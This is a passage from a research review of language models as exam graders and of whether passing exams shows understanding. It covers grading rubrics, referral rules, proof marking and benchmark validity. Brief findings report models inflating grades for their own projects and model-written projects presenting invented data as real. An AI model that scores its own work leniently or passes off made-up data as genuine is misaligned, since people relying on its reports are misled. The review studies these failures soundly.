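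The scheme also introduced a new kind of error. In one problem, a mass m hangs from a rope wound around a disk of mass M, and the master solution gives its acceleration as mg / (m + M/2). One solution gave an equivalent answer, a clumsier form of 2mg / (M + 2m). GPT-4 marked the final expressions as incorrect and gave 2 of 7 marks, although its instructions were to accept equivalent expressions. Listing likely alternatives for each criterion, as the 2026 Zurich rubric does, gives the grader something more definite to check.

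Kortemeyer and Nöhl revised their 2025 rubric twice, looking for items on which the ten runs disagreed or strong students seemed to do worse than weak ones. They did not look at the human marks until the end. After the revisions, R² for the totals was slightly lower, at 0.43 instead of 0.48. Their checks missed the copying errors in part 1(b) and two items that required a correct explanation without saying what it was. They recommend proofreading the rubric carefully and worrying less about its exact wording.

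The form of the criteria may matter more. In a test of AI-written research reports, *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between human and automatic graders was about 20 percentage points higher with yes-or-no criteria than with three levels. Chance explains part of this gain, because two graders picking at random would agree half the time with two options but only a third of the time with three. But *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several scales and found that people and models agreed most closely on one from 0 to 5. *Autorubric* (2026) recommends yes-or-no criteria where there is a defensible threshold and ones with several levels where quality varies by degree.

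Most steps in a physics solution suit yes-or-no grading, and the Zurich assistants already graded that way. Partial credit is then the sum of the steps, which works only if there are enough of them. In a first-year calculus exam at ETH, GPT-5 graded with the assistants' own rubric and agreed with them only moderately. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, attribute some of the problems to the rubric's small number of steps.

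With a purely additive rubric, a grader also cannot fail an answer for one fatal error, as the Polish committee did with the AI-written judgments. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that list deductions for errors separately. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Schaus and Ronval grade handwritten exams with additive yes-or-no criteria and calculate the score outside the model, as in Zurich. Their model also writes a justification that the examiner can check.

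### Which answers should go to a person?

Each of the three Zurich studies had a rule for referring doubtful work from the automatic grader to a person, but the rules differed in what counted as doubtful.

Under the 2024 rule, a person would grade an exam if its ten AI marks varied widely or its total was close to zero. This left 84% of the exams to the AI, but R² rose only from 0.46 to 0.49. Marks can be consistent but wrong if the AI misreads a solution the same way every time or grades the same faulty transcription ten times.

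Averaging repeated marks can hide grading errors, as it did for one student's Problem 1. With the detailed rubric, GPT-4's ten totals ranged from 5.5 to 14.5 out of 15 and averaged 11.5, the same as the assistants' total. But GPT-4 had given a total of about 2.7 points too many across five steps and about 2.7 too few across sixteen others. For the energy balance in part (d), it gave full credit in eight of the ten runs, while the assistants gave none.

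Averages and majority votes still help against random variation. In *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024), the most frequent mark over several runs was better than the mark from any single run on all three problems tested.

The chemistry exam shows the same difference on a larger scale. Cvengros and Kortemeyer had a newer model grade 296 students' exams five times. The ICC between single runs was 0.967 for the totals, so the model's total scores were highly consistent. But its marks matched the assistants' exactly on only 64% of the problem parts. Exact agreement is a strict test because many parts allow quarter points, but some of the model's errors were clear. In a sketch of electrons at different energy levels, it counted the arrow of the energy axis as an electron and gave no points for a correct answer.

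The 2025 rule instead compared each mark with a prediction. *Item response theory* estimates an ability θ for each student, and a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each rubric item. Discrimination measures how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. The probability that the student earns the item is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose a student's ability is 1 above an item's difficulty, and the discrimination is 1.5. The formula gives p = 0.82. If the AI's average credit for the item is 0.2, the gap is 0.62. This exceeds a limit of 0.5, so the item goes to a person.

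Kortemeyer and Nöhl also referred every item the AI had marked wrong, because it rejected correct work more often than it accepted wrong work. When they counted an item as wrong only if its average credit was 10% or less, they left half of the judgments to the AI, and the R² between its points and the assistants' points for those judgments was 0.91. When they counted anything short of full credit as wrong, they left 21% to the AI and the R² was 0.96, although the limit on the gap was looser, at 0.9 instead of 0.5.

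These figures make the AI grader look more accurate than it was. The study left out parts for which the AI had given zero on every item, on the assumption that the student had skipped them, but the assistants had given some credit for 43% of these parts. The number of accepted items also differs between students, and students with more accepted items get more points from both graders. If the AI gave full credit for every accepted item, and the assistants gave credit for exactly half of them in every exam, R² would be 1 even though half of the AI's judgments were wrong.

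The rule can also accept a wrong mark that fits the prediction, because ability and difficulty are estimated from the AI's own marks. It assigned high confidence to the grading of diagram 2(a), where R² was only 0.08. The method is also hard to apply to benchmarks, because it needs more test takers than rubric items, and a benchmark with hundreds of questions may compare only a dozen models.

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra itself flagged parts for review, such as when the writing was illegible, a student gave two conflicting results or the rubric did not settle a case. If it flagged even one criterion, the whole part went to a person. This left 13,453 of 21,420 judgments (62.8%) to the AI. The share was lowest in Problem 2, which contains the engine diagram, at 45.7%. For the judgments left to the AI, R² was 0.98, the slope 1.01 and the offset 1.18.

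Kortemeyer warns against treating 62.8% as the share of working time saved, because some judgments take longer than others and one reading of a passage can serve several criteria. The figure also doesn't show how many of the accepted judgments were correct. Because the flags come from the model's own reasoning, an examiner cannot set a stricter limit, as the 2025 rule allowed. Having people regrade a random sample of the accepted parts would show how often the model makes errors it doesn't flag.

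## Proofs and projects: credit for work that departs from the master solution

The yes-or-no grading in Zurich suited thermodynamics because an examiner can list most steps of a calculation in advance and check a number at the end. A proof question already states the result, so there is no final number to check. Students can often prove it in several ways, and every written proof leaves out some steps, so the grader has to decide which omissions matter. In an open project, students choose their own question, so there is no master solution.

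A problem from an introductory course shows the difficulty. Students must prove that 2n³ + 3n² + n is divisible by 6 for every natural number n. One student uses induction. The claim is true for n = 0, and replacing n by n + 1 increases the expression by 6(n + 1)², so it stays divisible by 6. Another factorises the expression as n(n + 1)(2n + 1) and shows that one factor is always even and one always divisible by 3. A third writes a single line:

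2n³ + 3n² + n = 6 × (1² + 2² + … + n²)

All three answers are right, but the last student relies on the formula for the sum of the first n squares without proving it. This is an elegant shortcut if the course has covered the formula, but otherwise the student has skipped nearly all the work.

### How often people agree on proofs

At Imperial College London, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues compared experts' marks for 65 answers to first-year questions on number systems and vector geometry (*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, 2026). Three experienced students had written the answers, some with deliberate misconceptions. One expert marked all 65 on a scale of 0 to 5 and two others marked half each, so every answer had two independent marks.

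The two marks were identical for 32.3% of the answers and within one point for 72.3%. Their correlation was 0.49 and the average gap was 1.08 points. Most of the answers were good, which tends to lower a correlation, but the marks differed by two points or more on 18 answers. The average gap on those was about 2.4 points, nearly half the scale.

Gohr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which four mathematics professors graded six proofs and disagreed more about how serious a mistake was than about whether there was one. The marking criteria developed at Imperial also leave graders to judge how serious a mistake is. An answer that uses "non-trivial properties" without proof gets 2 points, while one that uses "trivial results" without full justification can still earn 5, so the one-line proof above could get either mark.

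Gohr and colleagues tested an automatic tutor and had other models convert its feedback into marks. In the best version, these marks had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.64 with a single set of marks reconciled from the experts' two sets. By the Spearman–Brown formula, another expert's marks would have a correlation of about 0.57 with the average of two experts' marks, so the tutor was roughly as good as another expert. However, the team had used about half of the answers to develop the tutor's instructions.

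Agreement between graders can be much higher. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an automatic grader built on OpenAI's o3-mini each graded the same 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem from a computer science course, using the same rubric. The table shows how often they gave a solution the same quality level.

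| Part | Graduate and undergraduate assistant | Graduate assistant and automatic grader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% |
| E | 93% | 33% |

When the two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. Agreement should therefore be high where most answers are correct or the errors are hard to overlook. Agreement also depends on what graders judge. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether a model's end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether its logic was correct.

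A fixed structure helps too. Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2024), in *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing*, used a rubric of seven yes-or-no points for induction proofs, such as proving the base case and stating the induction hypothesis. Nine experienced teaching assistants received the rubric, detailed notes and graded examples, and matched the research team's marks on 86.6% of the points. Assistants from the university where the team had collected the proofs generally did better than the others. This figure cannot be compared with Imperial's 32.3%, because graders agree by chance far more often on yes-or-no points.

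Zhao and colleagues used four problems, including the divisibility problem above. Under their rubric, the factorisation and the one-line proof would get almost no credit, which is fair only because the question tells students to use induction. The rubric makes grading easier partly by ruling out other methods of proof.

### Strict and liberal instructions

The automatic grader in the five-part problem often found real mistakes but penalized them more harshly than the assistants did. It deducted marks for omissions that the course allowed, and sometimes for approaches that differed from the instructor's. An obvious remedy is to tell such a grader to be more generous.

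Sapkota and Murshed had six models grade a discrete mathematics exam that 28 students had taken, using strict and liberal instructions. The strict instruction required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal one allowed credit for valid ideas even if the notation or wording was poor, but not for reasoning the student had left out. The table compares the exam totals from five of the models with those from human graders.

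| Grader | Average gap, strict | Average gap, liberal | Correlation, strict | Correlation, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 8.0 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.5 | 8.2 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 14.7 | 11.8 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 16.0 | 11.3 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The liberal instruction brought every model's marks closer to the human totals, including those of the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose gap fell from 18.4 to 13.8 points. But it hardly improved the models' ranking of the students, and it made Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranking much worse. We would expect this if the instruction mainly raised everyone's marks.

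The effect also varied by question. On question 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average gap fell from 2.5 to 1.2 points and its correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.82. On question 7, the gap grew from 2.6 to 2.9 points and the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.08, perhaps because the model gave credit for ideas that weren't there.

Even the best totals, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the liberal instruction, had a root-mean-square error of 10.7 points. Giving every student the class average would probably have come closer, because the human totals spanned only about 30 points, which for 28 students suggests a standard deviation of 7 or 8. Sapkota and Murshed also wrote the liberal instruction after seeing that the strict one was too harsh, so it may help less on another exam.

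No single level of strictness would suit all of mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts and seven automatic graders marked five models' proofs for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Some automatic graders were far too generous in combinatorics, by up to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some were too harsh in complex analysis, probably because experts accept standard steps there without seeing them written out.

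The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2%, but it passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Out of 100 proofs, it would wrongly accept about 13 and wrongly reject about 8, so most of these errors cancel out in the pass rate.

### Methods the rubric does not cover

Gonzalez and colleagues told their experts to give full credit for any complete proof, even if it differed from the reference solution. German law examiners have a similar legal duty to give credit for defensible answers. In mathematics and science, a grader can usually work out whether an unfamiliar method is valid, but must do so without help from the rubric.

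In one physics question from *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, two boulders collide and stick together, and students must find their speed afterwards. One has a mass of 145 kg and a speed of 18 m/s, the other 360 kg and 10.7 m/s, and the angle between their paths is 26.5°. The rubric has three points, for splitting the momentum into two components, conserving each component, and combining them with Pythagoras' theorem. Ten students instead treated the two momenta, 2,610 and 3,852 kg·m/s, as sides of a triangle and used the law of cosines:

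p = √(2610² + 3852² + 2 × 2610 × 3852 × cos 26.5°) ≈ 6,296 kg·m/s

Dividing by the total mass of 505 kg gives the correct speed, about 12.5 m/s. This solution scores zero out of three if the rubric is read literally. The researchers removed the ten answers from their data, so their figures on grader agreement leave out the answers that most needed judgement.

One way to handle such answers is to write a rubric for each approach. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) groups several reference solutions by approach, and its automatic grader uses the rubric for the approach that a proof follows. On 90 proofs, a single mark from one model correlated with the human mark at only 0.56. Averaging five marks raised this to 0.73, and combining different models brought it above 0.8. Separate rubrics should work for a known alternative like the law of cosines, but an approach that nobody foresaw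 would have no rubric.

Extra rubrics can make automatic grading less consistent with human grading. According to *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), automatic graders agreed less with human experts when their marking scheme differed from the experts', even if the same model had generated both schemes from the same instruction. Part of the agreement between people and models therefore comes from sharing a rubric, although the experts did not follow theirs strictly.

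A valid method can also be too advanced for the course. Models often used powerful theorems where students would have had to work from definitions. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote a second rubric that penalises this, but it barely changed the marks. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.67 with this rubric and 0.69 with the general one. The experts used the general rubric, but they often deducted at least half the points when a model replaced the core of a proof with an advanced theorem. They may have seen this as a gap in the proof, as a grader might with the sum of squares.

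### A perfect score in a physics competition

The International Physics Olympiad is a competition for school students, but its marking scheme raises the same problem of how to credit work that departs from the master solution. Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, ran a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro five times on the 2025 theory exam and awarded it 30 out of 30 points each time. The exam was public before the model's release, so the training data may have included it.

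One part, worth 0.9 points, concerns MOND, a theory that modifies Newton's laws at very small accelerations. Contestants must find the speed v of a circular orbit at every distance r from the centre of a uniform sphere with mass M and radius R. In a common version of the theory, the actual acceleration a depends on Newton's gravitational acceleration g and a constant a₀:

a² / (a + a₀) = g

Solving for a and using v² = ar gives

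v = √(r × [g + √(g² + 4a₀g)] / 2)

where g = GM/r² outside the sphere and GMr/R³ inside it. This answers the question completely.

The official marking scheme, however, gives 0.1 points for the behaviour of v at very large distances and another 0.1 for its behaviour near the centre. Both follow from the formula. Far away, g is much smaller than a₀, so a is close to √(a₀g) and v approaches a constant, (GMa₀)^(1/4). Near the centre, g is also much smaller than a₀, and v grows in proportion to r^(3/4). All five of the system's solutions derived v for every r, but some left out these limits. Under the scheme, a solution with neither limit would get 0.7 points. Huang gave the full 0.9 because the question did not require the limits.

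This decision is reasonable and hardly affects a total out of 30, but the claim of a perfect score depends on it. Huang also did not penalise missing steps that an expert could easily fill in, and concedes that this is "a bit subjective". To compare the system fairly with the contestants, someone would have to mark their scripts just as generously.

The official material also contained errors. In another part, contestants read an orbital speed from a graph and use it to calculate the mass at the centre of a galaxy. The official marking scheme accepts values within 25% of 9 × 10⁸ solar masses. But the curve on the graph falls faster than physics allows, so the calculated mass depends on which point contestants choose, and an accurate reading near the peak gives a mass above the accepted range. Huang changed the scheme to accept any mass that fits the chosen point.

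Several earlier evaluations of the same exam used an automatic grader that gave full marks for a correct final answer and considered the steps only if the answer was wrong. This avoids penalising unusual methods but also rewards invalid reasoning like Carla's.

### Projects graded by seven models

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) adapts an assignment in which third-year statistics students choose a research question, find and analyse data, and write a paper whose results others can reproduce. The rubric for the models has 26 items worth 108 points in total, from the title to the discussion of the results.

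Seven models each served as both writer and grader, in all 49 pairings, with three runs of each. The writer had 40 minutes and 60 tool calls for its first version. A program then ran the code from scratch, and the grader received the files and a report on what had worked. The writer could revise the project twice, using the report and the grader's comments.

The projects' average score rose from 59% to 76% after revision. Some of this increase came from fixing violations that cost a project all its points, such as presenting invented data as real. Without the projects that scored zero, the average rose from 70% to 80%. Part of the gain came from having more time. When only models other than the writer marked the projects, the average rose from 58% to 73% with feedback and to 65% when the writer revised without any.

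When a grader marked the same final project three times, its marks differed by almost 4 percentage points on average, and about half of the score changes between rounds were no larger than the grader's own variation. Models gave their own final projects about 9 points more than the other graders did, although the two best writers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, gave themselves less.

Alexander also had the models grade 56 projects by real students and compared the results with teaching assistants' marks, using 22 shared rubric items worth 100 points.

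| Grader | Average difference from assistants | Average gap in either direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 41.4 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 41.0 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 27.7 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 22.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 13.9 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 14.0 | 0.46 |

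All seven graders gave lower marks than the assistants did, by 6 to 48 points on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest average difference only because many of its errors cancelled out, and it ranked the students least accurately. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked them most accurately but marked nearly every project far too low.

The assistants may have made allowances for students who were new to programming or to writing papers. The graders also had no report on whether the students' code ran, which could have lowered some projects' scores. In any case, the models' average of 76% can't be compared with students' grades, because the assistants marked on a very different scale.

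A high score also doesn't show that a project's conclusions are right. Alexander took one good project, planted a different error in each of seven copies, and had every model grade each copy three times. The original averaged 95%. Replacing the downloaded data with random numbers cut the average to 14%, because the rubric gives zero for invented data. Claude Haiku 4.5 still gave that copy 100%. A false main result lowered the average only to 92%, and three of the seven models deducted nothing for it.

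## What a passing grade shows about understanding

Marks can hide faulty reasoning in an exam, just as they can hide false results in a project. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) found this when he gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the coursework from a first-year physics course he had taught at Michigan State University.

### A course grade of 1.5

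The final exam had 30 questions. Students had chosen from a list of answers, but ChatGPT had to produce its own, so it could not gain points by random guessing. It got 14 right, or 47%. Kortemeyer then read the solutions as he would when grading by hand. Five of the 16 wrong answers were wrong only because of arithmetic errors, and five of the 14 right answers came from flawed reasoning.

A grader who ignored arithmetic and gave points only for sound reasoning would therefore have added five points and removed five, changing a third of the marks but leaving the total at 14. Kortemeyer estimated that hand grading with partial credit would have given a score between 46% and 50%.

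| Coursework | Weight | Conditions for ChatGPT | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 70% | One attempt, no help | 47% |
| Homework | 20% | Usually up to five attempts, with hints | 55% |
| Questions during a lecture | 5% | 10 of 12 right, 60% credit for wrong answers | 93% |
| Programming | 5% | Corrections from Kortemeyer, bonus task | 120% |
| Whole course | | | 54.6% |

The model's work earned a grade of 1.5 out of 4.0, enough for credit in the course but below the 2.0 average that students need to graduate. Its exams alone would have earned 1.0.

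The homework shows how unstable the results were. ChatGPT made calculation errors in 25 of 51 numerical problems and rarely recovered, even when Kortemeyer pointed the errors out. One thermodynamics problem appeared in both the homework and the final, with different numbers. ChatGPT failed it as homework, despite hints and several attempts, but solved it on the first attempt in the final. ChatGPT kept nothing from one chat to the next, so it could not have learned from the homework as a student might have.

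ChatGPT also took the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic ideas about motion, and got 18 of 30 questions right. Several of its errors are common among beginners, such as assuming that a pushed object immediately moves in the direction of the push, regardless of how it was moving before. In a stranger error, ChatGPT calculated that one block moved at a steady 2 m/s while another sped up from 1 to 3.5 m/s, but concluded that they never had the same speed because 2 was not among the values it had listed for the second block.

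Kortemeyer concluded that ChatGPT would narrowly pass while making many of the mistakes beginners make, and asked what this implied about the course. He also expected people to remain better at evaluating their own work. That advantage has at least shrunk. In his 2026 study in Zurich, GPT-6 Astra flagged uncertain grading decisions, and its other marks were close to the assistants'.

### From the exam to the subject

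People who infer understanding from an exam rely on three assumptions, usually unstated. The first is that the questions are a fair sample of the subject. If a student gets 80% on 30 questions, we expect about 80% on another 30 that the instructor could have asked. This holds for a model too, as long as it has not seen the questions and the new ones are of the same kind.

But a set of questions that samples a subject fairly for students can be a poor sample for models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score therefore does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers, which language models have often struggled with.

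The second assumption is that someone who can answer the questions can usually also do related tasks. Instructors do not have to test every skill, because students who have one skill often have related ones, but this may not be true of models. In Illinois, ChatGPT scored 5 points above the class average on the control engineering exams but 17 points below it on the projects.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue from measurement theory that researchers should stop using human tests on AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number although the robot has no pulse. Their basic model for the score X on one question is

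X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the ability we want to measure, λ is how strongly it affects the score, α is the score at zero ability, and ε is noise. A test has *measurement invariance* if test takers with the same ability have the same chances on every question, whichever group they belong to. If α or λ differs between students and models, a student and a model with the same total score can have different levels of ability.

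Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a personality test, so their example does not show that it affects exams. Some exam results suggest that it does, though. GPT-4 did best on the part of Aaronson's final that many students find hardest, and in Karlsruhe the two strongest models scored higher on hard questions than on easy ones. Still, exam questions have correct answers, unlike those on a personality test. A model that correctly derives the speed of a falling stone has solved that problem, regardless of what else it can do.

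The third assumption is that students' mistakes follow known patterns, so that a few well-chosen questions can catch them. Suppose that students who calculate the speed of a falling stone make only two mistakes. Some use Carla's rule that the speed equals the height, and others forget the 2 in v = √(2gh). With g = 10 m/s², the rules give these speeds in m/s:

| Rule | Fall of 80 m | Fall of 20 m |
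|---|---|---|
| Correct, √(2gh) | 40 | 20 |
| Carla's rule, h | 80 | 20 |
| Forgotten 2, √(gh) | 28.3 | 14.1 |
| Half the height, h/2 | 40 | 10 |

One exam question about an object's speed after an 80 m fall is enough to show which students know the correct rule, if only those students answer 40 m/s. But a model that halved the height would also answer 40, and the instructor had no reason to guard against a rule that no student uses.

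*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines a *keystone* as the smallest set of questions that people can answer entirely correctly only if they interpret a concept correctly. An interpretation classifies every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. The paper shows that a keystone is also a valid test of understanding for models if models can misunderstand the concept in exactly the ways that people do.

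That condition is stricter than necessary. The exam is valid for a model as long as every wrong interpretation the model might hold leads to a wrong answer on at least one question. In the example, adding the 20 m question exposes the half-height rule, which no student would use. Exams can therefore still test models that make unusual errors, but examiners have to find out what those errors are.

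### Right answers with wrong reasons

A simple way to look for such errors is to ask for reasons. *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers, recommends this because a model can also give a correct answer by reproducing text it has seen (*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls this memorisation and separates it from reasoning). Dong, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *CLR-Bench*, tested 40 models on 1,018 college-level questions from 16 subjects in computer science and AI. For each question, the model had to give a rationale and an answer. The combined score depends on both:

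| | Correct rationale | Partly correct rationale | Wrong rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

GPT-4 Turbo answered 63.3% of the questions correctly, but its combined score was 39.0%. The highest combined score was 42.3%, from a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Dong and colleagues conclude that models tend to guess.

The two totals alone cannot show this, because partly correct rationales lower the combined score too. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 questions:

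| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct rationale | 39 | 15 |
| Correct answer, partly correct rationale | 0 | 48 |
| Correct answer, wrong rationale | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, wrong rationale | 37 | 37 |
| Correct answers | 63 | 63 |
| Combined score | 39 | 39 |

Model A may have guessed 24 answers, whereas Model B's rationales were at least partly correct every time. Partly correct rationales may well be common, since a complete rationale for a multiple-choice question must also explain why each of the other options is wrong.

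GPT-4 Turbo's scores also fell by very different amounts depending on the type of question.

| Type | Questions | Answer only | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 217 | 82.5% | 51.7% |
| Several correct options | 111 | 78.4% | 46.0% |
| True/false | 316 | 63.9% | 49.5% |
| Fill in the blank | 105 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Open-ended | 269 | 45.9% | 8.7% |

Open-ended questions make up about a quarter of the test but account for 40% of the fall. They already ask for an explanation, and the rationale must differ from the solution, so the 8.7% may partly reflect confusion over what to write. On the other questions, GPT-4 Turbo's score falls from 70% to 50%. On fill-in-the-blank questions it rises slightly, because a wrong answer with a correct rationale earns half a point.

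Another weakness is that GPT-4o, one of the models tested, drafted the reference rationales and helped to grade, although experts checked its work. The leaderboard also contains no students, so we do not know how many students would give a complete rationale for each correct answer. CLR-Bench does support the narrower conclusion that these models answer correctly more often than they can justify their answers. Kortemeyer's five right answers with flawed reasoning fit this pattern, as does GPT-4's correct verdict on the Bell inequality, which it justified with an unrelated theorem.

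### Stating a concept and using it

A model can also explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of the Russian legend. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, but answered correctly when asked whether the word rhymed.

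Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. For each concept a model had defined correctly, they then gave it three kinds of task.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
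| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that a model guessing between yes and no would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the doubling for making the numbers look bigger. But the post halves all three rates, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the first. The standard errors support their account. Each model produced 32 examples, so an undoubled rate of 0.4 would have a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 32), or about 0.09, which is the error they report for most single models.

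The post's other objections are stronger. Students also memorise definitions that they cannot apply, so a correct definition does not prove understanding even in people. The study gives examples of mistakes that its authors think nobody who understood the concept would make, but its argument depends on how often people who can define a concept fail to use it, which it did not measure. The post's author guesses that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

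Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the first objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to define a concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could classify ten more. This longer test predicted success only slightly better than the definition alone. However, their standard for understanding is very strict because it requires the correct interpretation in every possible case. By that standard, a poet who misjudges one borderline rhyme does not understand rhyme.

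Two other tests measured whether models agree with themselves. In the first, a model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later had to say which it was. In the second, it wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also graded answers it had made slightly wrong on purpose. Both scores again run from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for chance.

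| Model | Disagreement about its own examples | Disagreement about its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Average of all nine models | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Mancoridis and colleagues treat the second score as a lower limit on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve of its own wrong answers. This assumes that a model disagrees with its own answer only when it has misunderstood the concept. In their example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose parents are second cousins are third cousins, but then disagreed with its own answer. It may have misunderstood the concept or only miscounted the generations.

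The two tests also do not seem to measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a common weakness behind both scores.

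All these models date from early 2025 or before, and only repeating the tests with current models would show whether the gap remains. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns a simpler skill. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested whether models can follow a definition in the prompt, using 1,244 questions that give a familiar word a new meaning. It found that applying such a definition "is rarely the problem" for GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra. But the questions were multiple choice and the models did not have to recall the definition, so these models could still have trouble producing examples of a concept they know.

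### How often researchers check what a benchmark measures

Construct validity is a problem for all kinds of benchmarks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 38% of the benchmarks used human exams or other existing material.

| Feature | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark should measure | 78.2% |
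| Give evidence or arguments that it does so | 53.4% |
| Compare models with people | 32.4% |
| Report uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers considered almost half of the definitions contested. The percentages are approximate because reviewing a paper, like grading an exam, depends on judgment. On 46 papers that two reviewers assessed, their agreement was only 0.52, measured with a version of kappa.

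Two of the review's eight recommendations would have made Kortemeyer's test more informative. One is to measure separately the other skills a task requires, such as arithmetic in a physics exam. The other is to analyse the errors, because failures unrelated to the ability being tested are a sign of low validity. On the physics final, arithmetic alone caused 5 of 16 failures, so giving the model a calculator would have made the score a better measure of its ability in physics.

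Bean and colleagues also recommend asking the same question in several phrasings, since models can be sensitive to wording. Exams rarely do this. Kortemeyer tried it with one question from the Force Concept Inventory, changing the situation and the order of the options, and ChatGPT's result stayed the same. Bean and colleagues prefer new questions to reused ones, partly to avoid contamination. A new exam that an instructor writes for a current class meets this recommendation and still provides a student baseline.

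### Why a pass may show understanding after all

Understanding can't be observed directly in students or in models. Universities award degrees on the evidence of exams, coursework and conversation, and anyone who rejects the same evidence for a model needs a reason. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that we know how people misunderstand things but not how models do. But our knowledge of human misunderstanding is less reliable than their argument requires, because students pass by memorising standard problems, and Carla can get full marks from a grader who checks only her final result. A bare pass also shows only partial understanding in a student, so it is unfair to require complete understanding from a model with the same grade.

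The evidence of understanding is stronger when a grader reads the reasoning. Suppose we think a solver is as likely to understand a topic as not. The middle columns of this table give invented percentages for how often each kind of solver would produce the work.

| Work submitted | Solver who understands | Solver who does not | Resulting probability of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final result | 90% | 30% | 75% |
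| Correct result with a valid derivation | 80% | 4% | 95% |
| The same, but the solution is public | 80% | 40% | 67% |

The last column is the second column divided by the sum of the second and third. A valid derivation is much better evidence of understanding than a bare result because it is hard to produce by luck. Most of this advantage disappears if the model could have memorised the derivation, so grading the reasoning is most useful when the exam is new.

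A model's accuracy on single steps is also evidence of understanding. On the text problems that Gemini 3 Flash failed in Classroom Final Exam, it still got most single steps right when given the earlier results. A model that merely guessed final answers would not do this, so Gemini evidently had much of the knowledge that the problems required.

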